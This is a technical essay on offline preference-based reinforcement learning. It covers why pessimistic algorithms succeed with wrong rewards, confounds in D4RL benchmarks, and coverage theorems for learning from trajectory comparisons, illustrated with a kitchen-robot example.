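Cloning explains why a policy trained without rewards can match the recorded behaviour, but not why it would do much better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report such results in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On Hopper's medium data, where the recorded behaviour scores 44 and cloning scores 53, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC scored 94 with zero rewards, 92 with random rewards between 0 and 1, and 92 with the sign of the true rewards reversed. With the true rewards it scored 85.

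The explanation starts from a small grid world with a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, and otherwise continued to the time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm trained on any of the three wrong rewards found the key, while cloning failed. The algorithm gave low values to anything the data didn't cover, so it treated a recording that stopped early as leading to states outside the data. It gave the highest values to the key, where the data always showed what happened next.

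The kitchen robot example shows how this differs from taking recorded actions one at a time. Suppose the cooks in the logs sometimes walked with a full pot and sometimes ran. Each running step had a 50% chance of causing a stumble, and whenever a cook stumbled, a supervisor grabbed the pot and stopped the recording. Running is in the support of the data, so a cloned policy runs as often as the cooks did. It therefore stumbles regularly, and the data contain no actions for the state after a stumble.

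Now let every reward be zero, and let a pessimistic algorithm assign −10 to anything unrecorded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking is worth 0 and running is worth

$$0.9 \times \big(0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 0\big) = -4.5.$$

The policy walks, even though no reward penalizes spilling soup. It would still walk if a mistaken reward gave 1 for each step of running, since running forever would be worth about −6.4. But if the value for unrecorded actions were only −2, running would be worth slightly more than walking, so the pessimism has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong reward.

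Li and colleagues prove a general version. For a recorded reward $\tilde r$, right or wrong, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the support and 0 for a pair inside it. The sum runs over the whole future, so the constraint rules out recorded actions that lead off the data later. The algorithm contains no such constraint explicitly. The proof shows that a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data, however harsh it is elsewhere (down to some limit). One of those functions is $\tilde r$ minus a large penalty for leaving the support, and doing well under that one means staying inside.

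Keeping a policy within the data helps only if the data have what Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. This means that every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, is also nearly optimal for the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property, because following that policy is the only way to stay in the support. So do data in which longer runs are closer to optimal. With positive data bias, the theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy, provided the data also cover what the best policy does.

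To measure the bias, they propose training on all three wrong rewards, taking the lowest resulting score $J_{\min}$, and computing

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\min}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score. Taking $J^*$ as 100, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.9 for its medium-replay data, which contain many more ways of staying upright. HalfCheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, so length carries no information there, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

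### What this does to the preference results

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer, and two provably pessimistic actor-critic methods, ATAC and PSPI. The table averages their scores over the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, the four running datasets that Kim and colleagues labelled for Preference Transformer. Cloning averages 51 on the same datasets.

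| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 99 | 97 | 84 | 82 | 63 |
| PSPI | 101 | 100 | 69 | 71 | 65 |
| Decision Transformer | 85 | – | 78 | 82 | 81 |
| IQL | 85 | 28 | 48 | 34 | 42 |
| CQL | 88 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 31 |

Preference Transformer averaged 83.7 on these datasets with human labels, while ATAC averaged 84.0 with no reward. A score in the eighties is therefore not evidence by itself that a method learned anything from the labels.

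The labels may still have contributed. Preference Transformer trains its policy with IQL, and IQL did much worse than ATAC on wrong rewards. But the size of IQL's drop is hard to interpret. For the wrong-reward runs, the researchers deleted the recorded steps in which the robot falls, so that lying on the ground would not count as part of the support. That deletion alone cut IQL's average with the *true* reward from 85 to 28, below its average with zero rewards. The researchers suspect that the missing end-of-run signals made training unstable. So we can't tell from these experiments how much of an IQL-based score comes from the reward. For ATAC, where the deletion hardly mattered, the true reward added about 13 points.

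The "zero reward" policies also had some indirect help from the true reward, which the owner of a kitchen robot couldn't give them. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, the researchers tuned the settings separately for each dataset and reward, by testing policies in the simulator and keeping the settings with the best true score.

Among hindsight methods, Decision Transformer gives the most reason to doubt that the labels matter. Its scores on D4RL's nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert running datasets total 638 with true rewards and 613 with zeros in their place, so the rewards contributed very little. OPPO, which builds on the same model, totalled 718 against 429 for plain behavior cloning, but much of that gap may come from using a transformer that takes recent steps as input. OPPO has better support from a test in which Kang and colleagues gave the same trained policy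 the worst run's context and its total fell to 449.

### When the data favour the wrong thing

In many of these successes, the data already reflected human judgement. The simulator's designers decided that a fall ends the run, and the supervisor in the kitchen decided when to grab the pot. The policy learned the goal from the stopping rule instead of the reward.

A different stopping rule can do harm. If the kitchen logs stopped once the soup was in the bowl, without marking this as a success, a pessimistic algorithm would value serving soup as little as stumbling, and the policy would keep stirring. Li and colleagues avoided this in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, by marking the goal as a final state. ATAC then learned to insert a peg 82% of the time from true rewards and 92% from reversed ones, compared with 58% for cloning. They note that Meta-World data without this end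 signal generally have no positive bias.

They also warn that real data may be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. If the data reflect a social prejudice, relabelling them with a different reward can't easily remove it. This is the more worrying part of the result for preference learning, because a restriction strong enough to hide the faults of a bad reward model can also override a good one.

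The restriction isn't fully reliable as a safety measure either. In one test, the researchers deleted every step that incurred a safety cost from 16 datasets of simulated robots and ran ATAC on the remaining steps. The resulting policies stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 datasets.

### Data on which the labels have to matter

Defenders of preference learning can reply that D4RL's running tasks are a poor test of whether the labels matter. Shin and colleagues built tasks in which people want behaviour that the data don't favour. One dataset contains 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it. From these runs, they trained one policy to keep the pole upright, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it anticlockwise. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that show each behaviour.

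| Behaviour | Recorded runs | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The data restriction can't explain this, because all three policies learned from the same data. Every run lasted 200 steps, so length provided no information. In another task, the data showed a point moving between random locations, never in a complete circuit, yet it learned from the comparisons to circle the room anticlockwise. Six volunteers all managed to teach that behaviour. On the medium maze, the volunteers' labels led to a return of 123 with the best method of choosing questions, compared with 135 for the true reward and at most 35 for a constant or zero reward. The study was small, but staying near the data is very unlikely to have produced these results.

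Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced LiRE in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and collected new Meta-World and DeepMind Control data to meet the same objection. On eight Meta-World tasks, IQL succeeded 86% of the time with true rewards. With 500 scripted comparisons, LiRE reached 75%, Preference Transformer 41%, an ordinary single-step reward model 40%, IPL 24% and DPPO 15%. On D4RL's running tasks, Preference Transformer and DPPO had come close to the results obtained with true rewards. Undertraining explains part of the new gap, since the single-step model rose to 57% when Choi and colleagues trained it for 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300. Still, a bad reward evidently lowers success rates a great deal on these data, except in opening a drawer, where even the single-step model succeeded 98% of the time.

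*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which training with random or constant rewards fails, instead of D4RL. Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite for the same reason. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also avoids D4RL and tests on Meta-World, with one demonstration and 100 or 200 labels.

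Others still rely on D4RL scores. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Uni-RLHF's labels for D4RL datasets. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* also tests on D4RL, but it reports how closely the learned rewards correlate with the true ones. This checks the reward model without depending on a policy's performance, although only on recorded steps.

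### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

In a hypothetical set of kitchen logs, half the cooks serve soup in bowls and half in mugs, equally well and in equally long runs. One judge prefers bowls and another mugs. Researchers train one policy on each judge's labels and keep everything else the same. If the labels determine how the policies behave, one will serve soup in bowls and the other in mugs. If the data restriction determines it, both will serve the same mixture of bowls and mugs.

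The spinning pole comes close to this test. For a benchmark where only one goal makes sense, such as running, the experiment needs control conditions instead:

| Condition | If the labels do the work | If the restriction does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | Good score | Good score |
| Shuffled labels | Poor score | Good score |
| Reversed labels | Very poor score | Good score |
| Zero reward | Poor score | Good score |
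| Real labels, no restriction | Good score | Poor score |

Shuffling randomly reassigns the recorded answers among the pairs of clips. The reward model still trains on the same clips and the same number of answers, so shuffling removes only the information about what people preferred. This makes it a better control than setting all rewards to zero, which also removes the reward model's noise. With only 100 labels, some shuffles will leave most labels correct by chance, so the researchers should repeat this condition many times.

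The labels' contribution is then

$$\frac{J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{shuffled}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{shuffled}}},$$

where $J_{\text{true}}$ is the score with the true reward. Suppose the real labels give 80, the shuffled ones 70 and the true reward 85. The usual comparison credits the method with 94% of the true reward's performance, but the labels recovered only two thirds of what a reward could add. If $J_{\text{true}}$ and $J_{\text{shuffled}}$ are nearly equal, the dataset can't test preference learning at all.

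The researchers would have to fix all settings in advance or choose them without using the true score to avoid the leak in the survival experiments. They should also use human labels instead of scripted ones.

The last row of the table matters because both explanations can be partly right. Suppose real labels raise the score from 50 to 90 with the restriction and only from 5 to 10 without it. The labels would then add 40 points, but only for a policy that stays near the data.

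## How much of the preferred behaviour the data must cover

If a judge prefers soup served in mugs, a policy can learn this from the preference only if some cook in the data served it that way. It is less clear whether the data must contain complete examples of the preferred behaviour or only its separate steps. In a long task, every step may be common in the logs even though runs that get every step right are extremely rare.

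### Covering steps and covering whole runs

Let $p_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a target policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $q_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the recorded data, whose distribution over runs is $\mu$. *Per-step coverage* is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_{\text{st}} = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{p_h(s,a)}{q_h(s,a)}.$$

*Per-trajectory coverage* applies the same idea to a whole run $\tau$:

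$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}.$$

Confusingly, a low number means good coverage in both cases.

Suppose a recipe has ten steps with two options at each, and the cooks in the logs chose at random. At each step, the best policy makes the right choice with probability 1 and the cooks made it with probability ½, so per-step coverage is 2. The cooks made all ten of these choices with probability $1/2^{10}$, so per-trajectory coverage is 1,024. In 100 recorded runs, each right choice would appear about 50 times, but there would be only a 9% chance that at least one run contained all ten.

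When every recorded step has a reward, per-step coverage is enough for a cautious algorithm. The $C^*$ in Kumar and colleagues' comparison with cloning measures this kind of coverage. A preference label applies to a whole run and doesn't show which steps made it better or worse, so learning from preferences could require more than per-step coverage.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits the labels

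Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for learning from comparisons of whole runs. In its simplest form, their algorithm, FREEHAND, already knows what each action leads to and has to learn only the reward:

1. Fit a reward function to the labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well. These form the *confidence set*.
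3. For each policy, find the reward function in the set under which that policy compares worst with the recorded behaviour.
4. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

Suppose the cooks pour half the time and use a ladle half the time, and the labels favour the ladle. Two reward functions fit the labels equally well. Both give 1 for pouring and 3 for using the ladle, but the first gives 6 for lifting the pot by its lid and the second gives −4. The recorded behaviour averages 2 under both. Using the ladle beats that average by 1 under both functions, while lifting by the lid beats it by 4 under the first and falls short by 6 under the second. FREEHAND chooses the ladle because it does better in the worst case.

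Labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so step 3 compares each policy with the recorded behaviour. Subtracting the recorded average removes the unknown level.

With $N$ comparisons, the chosen policy falls short of the target policy by at most

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_{\text{tr}}\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

except with probability $\delta$. Here $c$ is a fixed constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions under consideration, and $\kappa$ depends on how sharply labels respond to differences in reward. The class must contain the true reward, which may be any bounded function of the whole run. The data have to cover only the target policy, a much weaker requirement than the global coverage that DPO needs. But the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $C_{\text{tr}}$, so in the ten-step recipe the bound asks for 512 times as many as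 it would if $C_{\text{st}}$ could take its place.

If FREEHAND also has to learn what actions lead to, it keeps a second confidence set for the dynamics, and the bound gains a second term. For that term, the data need to cover only individual steps, even when the reward depends on the whole run. Missing combinations of steps are therefore much less of a problem for learning the dynamics than for learning what people want.

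### A version that can run

Step 3 is computationally hard for large classes of reward functions such as neural networks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a game between a policy and a reward model. The method, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the labels. A second reward model $r$ then tries to make the current policy look bad compared with the recorded behaviour, and pays a penalty for departing from $\hat r$:

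$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\{r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\}-\{\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\}\big|\Big].$$

If $\hat r$ gives two runs totals of 3 and 2 while $r$ gives them 5 and 1, the gaps between the runs are 1 and 4, so the difference inside the bars is $4-1 = 3$. Adding 10 to both totals under $r$ would not change this difference. The policy then shifts towards actions that still score well under $r$, and updates to $r$ and the policy alternate.

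This penalty needs pairs of runs but no labels, so APPO can use a large unlabelled dataset to limit how far $r$ deviates. The version for fixed data searches over value functions instead of rewards and links those value functions to $\hat r$ with a learned model of the dynamics, so it needs only standard optimisation. On continuous control tasks, APPO performed about as well as the leading methods.

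The guarantee for APPO still assumes bounded per-trajectory coverage. It makes FREEHAND's kind of caution affordable without making a smaller dataset sufficient.

### Labels that can't tell two tastes apart

Zhan and colleagues also prove that per-step coverage isn't enough for comparisons of whole runs, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. In a kitchen version of their proof, a cook either adds a portion of salt or waits at each of the last two steps. One possible judge likes salt and scores each portion 1 and each wait 0. Another dislikes it and reverses those scores. Half the recorded cooks add salt at the first of these steps and wait at the second, and the other half do the opposite.

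| Run | Frequency in the data | Total if the judge likes salt | Total if the judge dislikes salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, wait | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, salt | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Salt, salt | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait, wait | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step coverage of either judge's favourite run is 2. But every recorded run is worth 1 to both judges, so every label is a coin flip, and even a million labels would not help identify which judge the robot is cooking for. Whatever policy the robot learns, the policy's shortfall averages 1 over the two judges, out of a possible 2.

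The general theorem applies to any per-step coverage $C$ above 1 and any task of at least two steps. It gives a minimum worst-case error proportional to the smaller of $C-1$ and 1, and the number of labels doesn't appear in it at all. (A second theorem shows that the error can have to grow with $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/N}$. In its hard case the two kinds of coverage are equal, so it doesn't help to decide between them.)

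### A guarantee from per-step coverage

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* seems to prove the opposite. Its algorithm, OPAC, searches for a reward function and a value function together. It picks the pair that makes the current policy look worst relative to the recorded actions, with penalties for fitting the labels badly and for violating the Bellman equation. It then raises the probability of actions with high values and repeats. With $n$ comparisons and runs of $H$ steps, the leading term in its error is

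$$K\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{st}}}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ depends on the preference model. Apart from $K$, going from ten steps to twenty multiplies the required comparisons by 16. Over the same change, per-trajectory coverage of the random cooks' data rises by a factor of 1,024.

The two papers make different assumptions.

| | FREEHAND | OPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of recorded runs | Any distributions over runs | One Markov policy |
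| True reward | Any bounded function of the whole run | A sum of step rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Reward class | Contains the true reward | Contains the true reward |
| Value class | Not needed | Can represent the values of every policy considered, and Bellman updates under every candidate reward |
| Dynamics | Known, or in a class that contains the true dynamics | No separate model |
| Coverage in the bound | Per trajectory, at worst | Per step |

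A *Markov* policy chooses its action using only the current state and step number. OPAC assumes that a single Markov policy produced the data, and this assumption resolves the conflict. The salt example meets OPAC's other conditions, since its step rewards are between 0 and 1 and a simple table can represent every reward and value. But no single Markov policy could have produced its data. If the state doesn't record whether the soup already contains salt, a Markov cook who adds salt half the time at each step will add two portions in a quarter of the runs and none in another quarter.

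The proof for OPAC uses the assumption in one inequality, taken from earlier work. Let $g$ be the error in the learned reward at each step. Then

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h g\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C_{\text{st}}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g\Big)^2\Big].$$

If the learned reward wrongly favours salt, $g$ is 1 for each portion of salt and −1 for each wait. For a policy that salts twice, the left side is $2^2 = 4$. In the linked data, the errors cancel in every run, so the right side is 0 and the inequality fails. With a Markov cook, the total error is 2 in a quarter of the runs, −2 in another quarter and 0 in the rest, so the average of its square is 2. The right side is then $2\times2\times2 = 8$, and the inequality holds.

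Independent choices stop errors at different steps from cancelling every time. In the ten-step recipe, this also makes a large difference to a finer measure of coverage that Zhan and colleagues define. It compares how wrong a reward function can be about the target policy with how wrong it is about recorded pairs:

$$C_r = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\big[(\Delta(\tau^0)-\Delta(\tau^1))^2\big]}},$$

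where $\Delta$ is the true total minus the total under $r$. FREEHAND's bound really depends on $C_r^2$, which never exceeds $C_{\text{tr}}$. If the reward can be any function of the whole run, $C_r^2$ is about 512 for the random cooks. If it has to be a sum of step rewards, $C_r^2$ is only 5. In the salt example it is infinite. So the two theories agree on the easy case and on the impossible one, and the question for a new dataset is whether a wrong reward could go unnoticed in the recorded runs.

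(APPO's analysis also assumes summed step rewards and a single behaviour policy. Its dependence on per-trajectory coverage may therefore come from the method of proof.)

### Why mixed datasets are awkward

Two cooks with Markov policies can together produce the salt data if one always salts first and the other always salts second. Mixing their logs creates a link between the steps that neither cook's policy contains. Such mixtures are common and include D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, so OPAC's theorem doesn't strictly apply to either. Mixed datasets may still work, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a low $C_{\text{st}}$ doesn't guarantee that they will.

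Recording more of the state helps to expose the problem. If the logs note whether the soup already contains salt, the recorded cooks become a single Markov policy, because they add salt at the second step exactly when there is none. Per-step coverage then becomes infinite, since nobody in the data salts a salted soup or leaves an unsalted one unsalted at that step. The data had the same gap before, but the coverage figure now reflects it.

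Someone who can still influence the recordings should have the cooks vary their choices independently. Runs with two portions of salt and runs with none would quickly show what the judge prefers, while more runs in the same two patterns, or more labels on them, would not.

### The constant that grows with the run

The factor $K$ in OPAC's bound is easy to overlook because the result is stated for a fixed preference model. It arises because, when one run is far better than the other, a label gives little information about the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better run is preferred with probability 0.99988 if it leads by 9 and 0.99995 if it leads by 10, so distinguishing the two leads takes thousands of labels.

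The proof allows for the largest lead possible, which is $H$. If the judge's log-odds equal $\gamma$ times the difference in totals, then for long runs

$$K \approx \frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma}\,e^{\gamma H/2}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and ten steps, $K$ is about 210, which multiplies the required comparisons by about 44,000. FREEHAND's $\kappa$ grows even faster, roughly as $e^R$, where $R$ is the largest total reward, and is about 22,000 when $R = 10$. OPAC's error therefore grows as $H^2$ with run length $H$ only if $K$ stays bounded. If judges become less sensitive as runs get longer, with $\gamma = 1/H$, $K$ no longer grows exponentially, but it is still about $3.2H$, so the error grows as $H^3$.

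These are worst cases. If each right choice in the ten-step recipe is worth 1, two random runs typically differ by about 2, and labels are still informative at that gap. Pairing runs of similar quality helps, because comparing an expert with a beginner reveals little. Shorter clips also limit how much the two can differ in score, but neither theorem covers clips directly, because both assume comparisons of whole runs.

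### What a single score costs

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that when each run has a numerical score, OPAC's error is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{st}}/n}$, with no exponential factor. It also shows that no algorithm can in general achieve an error below order $H^2/\sqrt n$, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy may take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The corresponding lower bound for data with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Recording only the final score can therefore require on the order of $H$ times as many runs, which could mean 100 times as many for a task of 100 steps.

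The hard case is again a chain of two-way choices with random data and no uncertainty about what happens next, so the extra difficulty can't come from exploration or learning the dynamics. However, per-step coverage is always 2 in this example. The lower bound therefore confirms how the error depends on $H$ and $n$, but not how it depends on coverage.

The scores in the proof are also very noisy. A ten-step run with a true total of 6 gets a score of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the scores were exact, 11 suitably varied runs would determine the value of every choice in a ten-step chain, because the total is a sum involving 11 unknown numbers. It would be worth checking whether a less noisy score is available before collecting thousands more runs.

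### When every step has to succeed

So far the goal has been a sum, and a run with nine good choices is nearly as good as one with ten. Now suppose the soup is edible only if all ten choices are right, and the logs record only whether it was edible. The outcome is the product of ten step results, each 0 or 1. For this kind of goal, the same paper proves that the worst-case expected shortfall of any offline algorithm is at least

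$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

For a ten-step recipe and 256 runs, this is 1/8. Getting below 1/8 takes more than 256 runs for that recipe and more than 268 million for a thirty-step one, even though per-step coverage is 2 in both cases. The required number of runs grows with per-trajectory coverage because a run provides almost no information unless it contains the entire right sequence.

The paper measures this loss of information with a coefficient that divides the average squared difference between two sets of step rewards, summed over the steps, by the average squared difference between the resulting outcomes. If reward functions give the random cooks 1 for the right choice at each step and 0 for the other, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards, the coefficient is 1. If every step has to succeed, it reaches 5,120 for ten steps, because two opposite recipes differ on every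 choice but give the same outcome on all but two of the 1,024 possible runs. An extended version of OPAC has a guarantee that grows only polynomially with $H$ when this coefficient and a similar one for the Bellman updates stay small. This version must also be given, in advance, the rule that combines step results into the outcome.

Comparisons do not solve the problem if the judge looks only at whether the soup was edible, because about 99.8% of random pairs would contain two failures. A judge who gives credit for partial progress would supply more information, but the labels would then describe a slightly different goal. The best remedy is to record the result of each step. In this example a single run would then be enough, because a wrong choice shows that the other option was right.

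### Labelling actions instead of runs

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, which remove the need to work out which step deserves the credit. The data must then cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions it takes there, and must include comparisons of each of those actions with every available alternative. Whoever designs the questions can arrange these comparisons more easily than they can change which states the logs contain.

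The guarantee depends on the range of advantages instead of the range of total rewards. One action rarely changes the outcome as much as a whole run does, so using advantages can avoid the exponential growth in $\kappa$. If the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin, the number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many.

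However, the judge has to know how good each action would be if the best policy took over afterwards, a difficulty shared by OAP's action questions. The bound also grows with the number of actions, so it is of little use for a robot hand with 24 motors. It suits tasks where a knowledgeable person chooses among a few options, such as a clinician deciding between treatments, and where the logs already contain the situations that call for that choice.
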